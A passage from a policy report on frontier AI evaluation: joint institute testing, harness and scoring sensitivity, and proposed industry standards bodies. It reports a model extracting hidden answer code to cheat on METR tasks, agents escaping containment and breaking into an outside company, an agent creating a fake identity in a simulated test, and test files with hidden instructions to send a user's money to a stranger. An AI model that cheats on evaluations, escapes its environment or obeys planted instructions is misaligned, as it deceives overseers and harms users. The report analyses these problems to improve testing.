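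On the harder British challenges, the technical report gives o1 a score of 46%, the same as the best comparison model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the US institute, gives o1 36% in its official summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Presumably one of the figures is an error.

The institutes' formula gives a standard error of about 8 percentage points for a score of 45% on 40 tasks. This accounts for randomness and the choice of tasks, but not the design of the harness. The early version of o1 often made errors when it called tools or formatted its output, so the institutes adjusted their prompts and added ways to recover from errors before the final run. Without these changes, the score would probably have been lower.

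### The network's joint exercises

The network's November 2024 pilot, led by the US, the UK and Singapore, included results in Swahili and Yoruba. The second exercise had one strand on how well models follow safety rules in different languages and another on cybersecurity. According to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and the UK led the language work. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on its own platform, and other members annotated the responses in languages they knew. The network's report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), examines nine of these languages in detail, including Cantonese and Telugu.

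The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Every member except the US took part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. In the first, Singapore gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were open requests for help with fraud, while others were innocent requests that led the model to a file with a hidden instruction, such as one to send the user's money to a stranger. The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%.

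Language explains only part of that spread. Each figure comes from a single run, and some tools failed because of errors in translating their code. People also disagreed about what counted as safe, for instance whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Two other models scored the same transcripts. One disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The models were usually more lenient than the annotators. If a standard named the tasks but let each developer choose its own grader, the same behaviour could receive quite different safety ratings.

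The UK led the second strand, which comes closest to a controlled experiment on the test set-up. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open-source models, labelled E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 easier tasks. They agreed on a baseline and then varied one setting at a time. In the table, tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and temperature controls how random its output is.

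| Setting | Baseline | Variation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.7 | 0.55 to 1.15 | From the lowest to the highest setting, E's average Intercode score fell by about 39% of its value; F's changed little |
| Prompt | Standard instructions | Two prompts asking for more explicit reasoning | On Intercode, E fell from 67.5% to 62.0% and 62.8%, and F from 56.5% to 55.6% and 50.8% |
| Token limit | 2.5 million | 5 million | Negligible for E on Cybench |
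| Tools | Bash and Python | One of them removed | Scores fell slightly; without the Python tool, token use on Intercode rose 13-fold for E and 120-fold for F |
| Attempts per task | 10 | Fewer, by calculation | Uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts, then levelled off |

The choice of tasks mattered more than any of these settings. With the standard prompt, E averaged 67.5% on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench, and F averaged 56.5% and 8.2%. In a statistical analysis of all the runs, changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect. The models mostly worked around a missing tool, for example by running Python from the Bash command line.

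The temperature result shows that a specification can look complete but leave out relevant settings. F probably changed less than E because its other sampling settings already excluded unlikely words, while E had no such limits. Two teams that both recorded "temperature 1.15" and left the other settings at their own defaults would not have run the same test.

Faulty test environments also lowered the scores. The instructions for one Intercode task called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of environment faults in 40% of F's failed attempts and 13% of E's. The search was crude, and a stronger model might have worked around many of the faults. But an error as small as a wrong filename could falsely reassure a developer testing a model near a threshold.

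The published analysis compares models, tasks and settings, and shows how much a score depends on the set-up. It doesn't compare institutes, so it doesn't show how closely three teams' results would agree if they followed identical instructions.

Members did not have equal control over the work. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and scored them with its own tools. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya was best placed to spot the errors in Kiswahili but had no control over the judges. National income doesn't fully explain this division of work, since Canada, as far as the documents show, also ran no models in any exercise. A developer that joined a common standard on similar terms could contribute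 tasks and still depend on a rival's harness and grader for the result.

### What a test specification must fix

The US institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A planned industry authority might partly duplicate its work. By February 2026, CAISI had released a draft of *Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2) for public comment. NIST (2026) describes the draft as consistent with the preliminary consensus network members reached in San Diego. The network's first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), appeared in July and builds on the draft.

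The guidance starts from the purpose of a test, but most of it concerns details that two teams would need to match. A specification needs the model's exact version, its provider, and whether safeguards were on, because companies that host a model may compress its weights or shorten the amount of text it can take in. Testers should compare a few early results with the developer's published scores, which can reveal a degraded copy.

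The specification must also specify the exact versions of the tasks and the harness, because correcting a bug in either changes the test. It must list the prompts, tools, any internet access, reasoning effort, all sampling settings, number of attempts and token budget. Even then, scores may differ slightly, because outputs can vary even at a temperature of zero, for example because of how a provider batches requests.

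Teams need to score results with the same criteria and the same grader, and someone must check a sample of the grader's decisions against human judgement. Teams must also say how they combine several attempts into one score, report the uncertainty, and decide what to do if the model cheats. NAAIMES also considers it best practice to settle the experiments and the draft report before testers get access to the model. This would stop a developer from choosing whichever scoring rule kept its model below a threshold.

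It is harder to decide how far to standardise prompts and settings. NAAIMES advises testers always to judge outputs in the same way, but to decide whether to give each model the same prompts according to the purpose of the test. A prompt that suits one model may reveal little of what another can do. Identical conditions are better for comparing rival models, but a test for dangerous capability needs the conditions in which each model does best. Developers who share a threshold want to compare their models and also to find out the most that each can do.

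Careful elicitation also reduces the number of tasks left for scoring. Testers who refine their prompts on the same questions they report will overstate the model's ability, so the guidance suggests keeping 20% to 30% of a test for the final score. For Cybench, that leaves 8 to 12 tasks. If a model solves five out of ten, its score has a standard error of about 17 percentage points, which is too large to settle most close cases. The guidance calls its percentages a rule of thumb and recommends also considering the absolute number of tasks. A shared test therefore needs many more tasks than Cybench to support both elicitation and a precise verdict.

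The document leaves out much of what a common safety standard would need, including agent tests, tests of safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people, and the interpretation of results. It is not binding and sets no threshold. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members will next work on further guidance, especially on agents.

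### How to count cheating

METR, a third-party evaluator, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore calculated the result in three ways. The last three columns below apply an invented standard that requires extra safeguards at 16 hours, or two working days.

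| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval | Estimate reaches 16 hours | Upper end reaches 16 hours | Lower end reaches 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No | Yes | No |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes | Yes | No |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

A standard based on the central estimate would not require safeguards under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, but would require them under both alternatives. How the standard treats uncertainty matters as much. A cautious standard, which applies once the upper end of the interval reaches the threshold, would require safeguards even if cheating counted as failure. A standard that applies only once the lower end reaches the threshold would not require them even if METR discarded the cheating attempts.

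None of the three treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting those attempts as failures may understate its ability. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, although finding a hole in the test environment is some evidence of skill when the threshold is for cyber ability. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. A standard could require all three results and specify in advance which one triggers a response.

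METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals and fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A standard that counted only the score would have ruled out that judgement. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so two teams with the same rule on cheating could still get different results.

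A confidentiality agreement required METR to get approval for its post from OpenAI's communications and legal teams. METR says it understood the review as a check for secrets and did not change its conclusions because of it. Still, OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. Two teams might follow the same specification and get the same number, but only one of them might be free to publish it.

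### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a player must work out without instructions. It measures general problem-solving and was not designed as a safety test, but it shows unusually clearly what a harness can do. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the games, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second harness, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work is not lost.

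ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the adapter, but those runs used different levels of reasoning effort. At maximum effort in both, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, so the harness accounted for about 36 points. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter. If a standard set a threshold at 80%, Astra would be below it in the standard harness and above it in the adapter at every level of effort.

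OpenAI had already objected to the standard harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that turning on retained reasoning and condensing raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI's researchers argued that testers should use the settings that customers get in its products. ARC Prize defends the harness on the grounds that it gives every provider the same minimal interface, and now reports both results with labels.

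Readers can still confuse scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the 7.8% came from the standard harness. The fair comparison was 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a large gain.

For a test of dangerous capability, OpenAI's argument for realistic settings is stronger. An attacker who can buy a model with better memory will use it, so a score from a weaker harness may understate the danger. A developer wants the harness that produces the highest score on a public leaderboard, but when a high score on a safety test would delay a release, it may prefer the generic harness and can defend the choice as fair to everyone. Developers could agree to use a common harness for comparisons and to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold by its highest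 score with any harness available to users.

### When a shared test wears out

Even a perfectly specified test may stop being useful as models improve, because it can't distinguish between them once almost all of them score near the top. ARC-AGI-3 went from a hard test to a nearly solved one within weeks, at least in the provider adapter. A cyber test that every new model passes would show that they had all crossed a low threshold, but not whether any was close to a higher one.

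Developers may also train on a shared test, deliberately or because the questions appear in text they collect from the web. A model that has memorised the answers to a hacking test looks more dangerous than it is, and its developer adds safeguards it may not need, while a model that has learned to refuse the exact requests in a misuse test looks safer than it is. Models may also find it easier to recognise a familiar test as a test. Such recognition weakened OpenAI's scheming results in 2025. Agents in the third joint exercise sometimes realised that their surroundings were simulated, and one created a fake identity while advising that such simulations be used responsibly.

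The usual response is to keep the questions private. The UK institute did so for most of its cyber challenges for o1, and Canada's institute argues for being open about methods while keeping sensitive datasets secret. But outsiders can't find mistakes in tasks they never see, and the wrong file name in Intercode was found because people could inspect the task. Private questions may also leak to the developer, because a tester who uses the developer's API sends them through the developer's systems. The tester therefore needs a promise that the developer won't keep them.

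A second reply is to set a minimum effort and let the set-up change with the models. A standard could require at least ten attempts per task, a harness at least as strong as the developer's own product, and a token budget large enough that raising it further no longer improves results. Models E and F reached that point before one million tokens. A fixed limit based on them might be far too low for later models, and NAAIMES cites other UK work in which larger budgets raised success rates on cyber tasks.

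Developers could also agree on methods and let each company choose its own questions. The NIST draft and the network's guidance take roughly this approach. Shared methods go out of date more slowly than a list of tasks, but they bring back the problem with o1, where two competent teams tested the same ability with different tasks and ranked the model differently. A small set of private tasks, common to all developers, would make results comparable while each company continued its own wider testing. An organization would have to hold those tasks and replace them as they became less useful, and every developer would have to trust it not to show them to a rival early.

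## The Frontier Model Forum and the planned standards authority

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In July 2026 xAI was the only major frontier laboratory outside it, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. The Forum publishes guidance on safety evaluations and helps fund new tests, but it has not published any tests of its members' models or judgements of their results. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a second body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which might do more of this testing and judging.

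### Who belongs to the Forum and who runs it

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* gives three conditions for membership. A company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must demonstrate a track record of safety through documentation, review processes and research. It must also clearly intend to contribute to the Forum's work. The second condition is the closest to a safety rule, but it concerns a company's past and includes no test members must pass. The report doesn't explain what happens to a member whose record gets worse.

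Six people sit on the board, one from each member company. Most of them work on policy. OpenAI's representative, for example, is its head of national security policy, and Microsoft's is its chief responsible AI officer. No outsiders have a seat, so the companies that would have to follow a demanding standard also decide whether the Forum writes it.

The Forum is small, with operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Administration took between 35% and 42% of its spending. Its budget is enough for expert meetings and reports, but regularly testing every member's new models would require far more money for staff and computing power.

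The separate AI Safety Fund has done more for common tests. The four founding companies and several philanthropies set it up in late 2023 with about $12 million. The Forum took over its management after the first manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and over $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grant paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions, with photographs and microscope images, that measures how well a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. Another paid for about 1,000 prompts on threats from bacteria. Developers that cannot agree on a procedure can still use the same questions, though the Forum doesn't require this.

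### What its reports settle

The Frontier Model Forum divides its work into biological risks, cyber risks, the security of the models themselves, and safety frameworks. Its website also lists a newer workstream on nuclear risks. Each workstream mostly produces short briefs and longer technical reports on subjects such as capability thresholds, safeguards and third-party assessment.

These reports define many terms and give some guidance on when to run evaluations. In its taxonomy of evaluations, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes benchmarks, which give repeatable scores comparable across models, from red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers to find flaws. The Forum also advises developers to repeat a safeguard evaluation if they retrain the model, build it into a larger system or give it a new tool, such as the ability to run code. The taxonomy, which the Forum describes as preliminary,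 doesn't specify the tasks, the number of attempts or the score that should worry a developer.

The work on biology goes further. A March 2025 brief sorts test results into those a developer should publish, those it should show only to trusted experts, and those it should keep private. The last two groups are restricted because a detailed account of what a model knows about pathogens could help an attacker. In May 2025 the Forum described what it called an emerging industry consensus on a core biological threshold. A model that reaches it may need further assessment, stronger safeguards or both. Agreeing on when to look harder is useful, but the word "may" leaves each company free to decide what to do next.

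The annual report mentions no duty on members to follow this guidance and no penalty for ignoring it. The members' own policies are better evidence that they are free to differ. After about three years in the Forum, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still disagreed on cyber attack in their frameworks. The Forum's reports may have influenced how each company wrote its framework, but they did not produce a common one.

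In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information. A signed agreement can create duties that a best-practice report cannot, though the annual report describes only the subjects it covers:

- vulnerabilities, such as a new jailbreak that gets past a model's safeguards;
- threats, meaning attempts to steal or tamper with frontier models;
- capabilities of concern, such as help with weapons or cyber attacks, or a model's ability to act on its own.

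The second category covers attacks on models but not attacks by them, so the categories suit the incidents of 2026 less well than cases in which people attack models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, other members had reason to want a report on the weakness in OpenAI's containment or the ability behind the attack. Either might fit under one of the other categories, but the agreement as described has no category for the incident itself.

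Of the two-developer games described earlier, the Forum in its present form could help with the assurance game but could not solve the prisoner's dilemma.

### Hassabis's proposal

The plan for a stronger body followed an improvised government intervention. In June 2026 the Trump administration froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Anthropic then negotiated for two and a half weeks, without any established procedure, to get them released. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted.

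On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States establish a permanent standards body. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The AI industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need expert staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests. Hassabis told Axios that most board members should be independent, with seats also for industry, government and open-source developers.

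A model that scored above certain levels on a set of benchmarks would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer as a "Frontier Lab". The developer would voluntarily hand over each such model up to 30 days before release. The body would test it for dangerous abilities in cyber attack, biology and other fields, and for attempts to deceive people or get around its guardrails. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories would help with tests that bear on national security. Once the procedure had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the American market. Hassabis doesn't specify who would decide whether the procedure was effective and robust, or what would count as a pass.

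He does address the problem of tests becoming less useful over time. The body would update its evaluations, perhaps every quarter at first, and replace those on which most models score near the top. Frontier labs would help develop the first tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret. The system would therefore be weakest at the beginning, when participation is voluntary and the companies being tested know the most about the tests.

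The body would only encourage Frontier Labs to publish technical details of their models, protect their systems, vet important staff and fund enough safety research. A company could presumably neglect all of these and still release a model that passed. Hassabis also suggested that the body might coordinate a slowdown among the Frontier Labs if the danger became serious enough.

The chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI supported the proposal within a day. Elon Musk of xAI endorsed it more mildly, calling it a good starting point for discussion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with the direction but wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models. Both plans included a test that a model could fail, but the proposal would let a private body, rather than the state, decide whether it had failed.

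TechCentral notes that the proposal would apply to models from every country but doesn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit theirs. Access to the American market would give companies that sell there some reason to comply. It would have little effect on a developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download, because its business doesn't depend on permission to sell in the United States.

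### From a public partnership to an industry plan

Hassabis hoped the body would be operating before the end of 2026, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took up the idea. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already in talks before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

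The White House had considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but by then the effort had stalled. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both explanations may be right, since the public opposition could have made officials reluctant. According to 李, the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

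The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), published on 24 September, reported that the companies were going ahead with plans for a body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. It was provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. The working group was discussing candidates for SAFA's senior posts, including Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI, were among the candidates for scientific adviser. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

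These details come from unnamed people cited by one news outlet, whose story others repeated. OpenAI has publicly confirmed that the three companies were working together on a standards body, but not its name, timetable or functions. No established news organisation appears to have reported a launch by early December 2026.

In late November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was still arguing for industry-wide standards. do Rosario (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, reports that he wanted developers to commit to common limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. He did not name a first limit or a starting date. Under such an agreement, someone would have to judge whether a company had reached the limit and whether researchers had reached the milestone. Hassabis's proposed body might have done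 this, since he gave it a possible role in a slowdown, but the reported functions of the new authority don't include making these judgments.

### What the authority would do

According to 李, the authority would support third-party testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how laboratories should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and set up a system for qualifying independent auditors.

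Support for outside testing could range from money for testers to standard terms of access. Standard terms would matter a good deal, because testers would no longer have to negotiate with each company over what it can remove from their reports. METR, for example, had to accept OpenAI's review of its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. A common contract could let a developer remove trade secrets but not conclusions about risk.

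Reporting rules would fill the disclosure gap that OpenAI pointed out in September. They would have to define an incident, set a deadline and specify who receives the report. Suppose an agent leaves its test environment, scans an outside company's network and causes no damage. A rule based on harm would not require the developer to report this, but a rule based on loss of control would. The second rule is more useful to other developers, who may be running agents with the same weakness.

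The third function could be the most important of the four, or achieve very little. Developers have promised to test for severe risks and apply adequate safeguards, but each decides what "adequate" means. If the authority defined the term, companies could no longer make the same promise and do quite different things. It could instead publish each company's own interpretation side by side, which would be easier to agree on but would change much less.

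The fourth function may be needed before the authority exists. Under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement from September, six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). All three of the authority's founders signed it. Unless the authority opened very quickly, they would have to choose their first auditors before it could qualify any, and it might then be awkward to disqualify a firm that a founder already employed.

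In September, the companies had not settled how membership in the authority would work or which developers it would include. They intended the authority to write the benchmarks used to decide which models need an assessment. They didn't expect Meta or many open-source developers to be in the first round, but a company outside that round could come under the standards later if its models became capable enough.

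The working group was also still discussing whether the authority should test models itself. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, already does some of this, but some members doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complex tests and favoured adding to the tests it runs. Nobody had decided how to divide the work or avoid duplication. The division also matters because an authority funded by developers might have a commercial reason to be lenient with them, which a government centre does not. But the government's priorities can change with an administration, and a private body could keep testing if they did.

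Another public institute, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), has offered to help with the technical side. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out plans to work with companies on practices that could later become formal standards. The institute says it isn't trying to impose requirements. It also argues that risks now appear earlier, during development. This is a problem for any scheme built around a test shortly before release.

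### How it compares with FINRA

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes rules for its members and can discipline them. Its power comes from both federal law and its own rules. The table compares it with Hassabis's proposal and the version of the authority reported in September.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The authority as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers that deal with the public | Voluntary review at first; later a pass would be a condition of release in the US | Undecided |
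| Government approval of rules | The SEC reviews rule changes and must approve most important ones | Federal oversight, with no procedure for approving rules | No government oversight |
| Examinations | FINRA inspects firms and can demand records and testimony | The body tests models up to 30 days before release | Support for outside testers and qualification of auditors; own testing undecided |
| Fines and other penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | No fines mentioned; later a failed model would lose access to the US market | Not set out |

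FINRA can enforce its fines mainly because membership is compulsory. The law requires brokers to belong, so a broker can't avoid a fine by resigning and carrying on as before. A developer could leave a voluntary authority and keep operating, so the authority can't enforce a penalty greater than what membership is worth to that developer.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, an agreement needed a penalty above 2 or above 10 to protect it, depending on how often an inspector catches a rushed release. Membership must be worth at least that much, or a developer that gets caught will leave instead of accepting the penalty.

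Hassabis expects Frontier Lab status to carry prestige, and told Axios that laboratories would value it. Prestige is a reason to join, but probably not a sufficient one for a company that believes one release could put it permanently ahead. Customers could strengthen the incentive by refusing to buy from developers outside the authority, and insurers could strengthen it too. Hassabis's second stage would strengthen it much more, because a developer that refused the test would lose the American market. That stage requires a law or some other act of government, which has stalled.

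Government approval of the rules protects people outside the industry. FINRA generally has to send a proposed rule to the SEC, which invites public comment and can reject the rule. Investors and smaller brokers can therefore object to a rule that favours the largest brokers. The authority reported in September would have no such review unless its founders created one. Government oversight might also have eased the companies' worries about antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

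FINRA's inspectors examine a firm's conduct, including its records, its supervision of staff and its treatment of customers, whereas Hassabis's body would mainly examine a product. A model could pass every test even though its developer had run dangerous experiments during training or ignored a warning from its own staff. Qualified auditors might cover some of this if they could inspect the developer as well as the model, but the September reports don't describe how much access they would get.

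Having few members could also make the authority financially dependent on each one. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can expel one without putting its budget at risk. The AI authority might begin with three companies, each supplying a large part of its income. If it failed a model from one of them, that company could threaten to stop paying, and the authority might have to cut its testing. Hassabis's majority-independent board would help keep the companies from controlling votes, but it would not remove this financial pressure. Several years' funding paid in advance would protect the authority better, because a founder could not take the money back after a bad result.

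### Who writes the rules

The most serious objection to the plan is that leading companies could use safety rules to hold back their competitors. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He wrote on 13 September that AI does need guardrails. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that "the dispute is over who writes them" and whose interests they protect.

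Rules that apply to every developer can still exclude some competitors. A month of testing, including the staff to manage it, costs a small company a larger share of its income than it costs Google. A standard may also rest on the assumption that developers sell access to their models and keep the weights to themselves. Hassabis wants laboratories to work with the body on critical weaknesses discovered after release. A company with a closed model can change it or switch it off, but a developer that has published its weights can't recall the copies. Smaller companies might also hesitate to hand an unreleased model to an organisation funded by their largest competitors.

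Hassabis had answered parts of this criticism in July. He said any organisation could become a Frontier Lab by building a model that met the criteria, and models below the frontier, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Open-source developers would have representatives on the board. The exemption is a good answer to the concern about cost, at least for companies well below the frontier, but whether it remains one depends on how the threshold moves.

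On an invented scale, a score of 60 means that a model gives serious help with cyber attacks. In the first year the best closed model scores 70 and the best open one 50. In the second year they score 90 and 65. If the threshold for testing stays at 60, the open model needs a test in the second year. A fixed threshold therefore covers dangerous models, but it gradually brings in smaller developers too. If the threshold is always 15 points below the best model's score, it rises from 55 to 75. This spares smaller developers, but the open model remains exempt even though it has become dangerous.

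Hassabis wants regular updates "to keep pace with evolving AI capabilities", which could describe either a fixed threshold or one that rises with the leading models. His other remarks favour a fixed threshold. He told Axios that within 18 months open-source models could have today's dangerous cyber abilities, along with graver biological and nuclear ones. If he is right, a rising threshold would exempt some of the models he worries about most. The promise to leave smaller developers alone can therefore hold only until their models become dangerous.

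Open models are also harder to control after release, so a requirement that falls more heavily on their developers may still be justified, even when it suits companies with closed models. A group of closed developers can't credibly make that judgement about their competitors, but a board with an independent majority could. Gomez's complaint is weaker against Hassabis's original proposal than against the plan reported in September, which had dropped government oversight. The reports don't say whether that plan kept the independent board or the open-source seats.

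李 describes the same worry within the industry, that the authority could become a barrier to entry and exclude open-model developers from writing the standards. Developers outside the planned first round would avoid the early costs but might later have to follow rules they did not help write. The founders could reduce this problem by publishing drafts and answering comments, as NIST did with its guidance on benchmarks, or by giving developers votes before their models reach the threshold.

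Some open-model developers reject the premise as well as the procedure. Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access, not technical barriers, according to TechCentral. His argument is somewhat convincing for cyber defence, where many people can use an open model to find and repair flaws. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because an attacker may need to succeed only once and defenders can't distribute a vaccine as quickly as a software update.

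Exclusion is a smaller risk for Meta than for Cohere, because Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and has the money to meet almost any testing requirement. Zuckerberg reportedly objected to new AI regulation in general. Huang went further and called predictions that AI could destroy humanity irresponsible and without a scientific basis. The three founders can reply that the authority's functions don't depend on such predictions, since a rule on reporting break-ins is useful even if the worst outcome is a stolen database. Opposition from Meta would still weaken a voluntary standard. If a well-funded competitor stays outside, each member has more reason to fear that it will lose customers by being careful.

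Cohere's later conduct supports Gomez's claim that he objects to who writes the rules, not to having them. In November 2026 Cohere signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", along with OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the signatories agreed to allow some independent testing, disclose their models' capabilities and risks, and develop and follow common technical standards. Six governments also signed, but Google and Meta did not. So Cohere and Mistral were willing to accept common standards in principle, at least in a declaration that governments had joined and that had no clear means of enforcement.

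Other critics think the authority would be too weak. Stan reports that Bill Gates considers self-regulation insufficient for AI. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. The Forum's record gives this some support. It has produced useful reports and tests, but its founders were planning another body three years later partly because it had no role in enforcing them.

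The founders' best reply is that an industry body could start work while the federal government was doing little, and could build up staff and tested procedures that a regulator might later adopt. This is a reasonable argument for a temporary arrangement, but officials might then treat the authority as a reason not to legislate, and its voluntary first stage could become permanent.

California may set its own standards without waiting for the planned authority. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that the state, rather than companies, should set baseline standards for all AI developers. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the recommendations would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and allow the state to order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency.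 These are proposals, but Newsom has already signed two laws that overlap with the planned authority. One creates a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. An auditor could therefore be qualified by the authority but fail to meet California's rules, for example if it depended too heavily on fees from the developer it was auditing.

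## The White House accord and the antitrust suit

In September 2026 the leading American AI developers moved towards common safety practices without signing a contract with one another. Anthropic and OpenAI made matching public promises on the 12th, and six companies signed a short statement of principles at the White House on the 29th. Between those dates, four customers of the largest developers sued, alleging that those developers had illegally agreed to slow down.

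### Matching promises on outside evaluators

The first promise came in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that developers must improve their models' abilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, his plan asks for outside evaluators with an employee's access to each laboratory, shared standards and limits among developers in democratic countries, and coordination that extends to authoritarian governments. Anthropic could begin only the evaluators' access by itself, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that it was doing so.

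Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the access would give evaluators, for example from METR, desks in Anthropic's offices, entry badges, company computers and permissions similar to those of its internal risk teams. They could speak directly to staff and publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

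This is much more access than outsiders usually get. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they tested released models through an ordinary customer's connection. A tester with only that connection can't check a developer's report that none of its agents left the test environment during training. An evaluator with a badge could read the network logs and ask the engineer who ran the experiment. The rule on redactions also improves on METR's agreement for its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, under which OpenAI could legally have blocked some conclusions about risk.

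Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's own employees. The evaluators have similar access, but a bank supervisor works for a regulator that can give the bank orders. An embedded evaluator who found a dangerous model could publish a warning, but Anthropic would still decide what to do with the model. Infobae similarly says that the promise lets others verify what Anthropic does but doesn't slow the company down.

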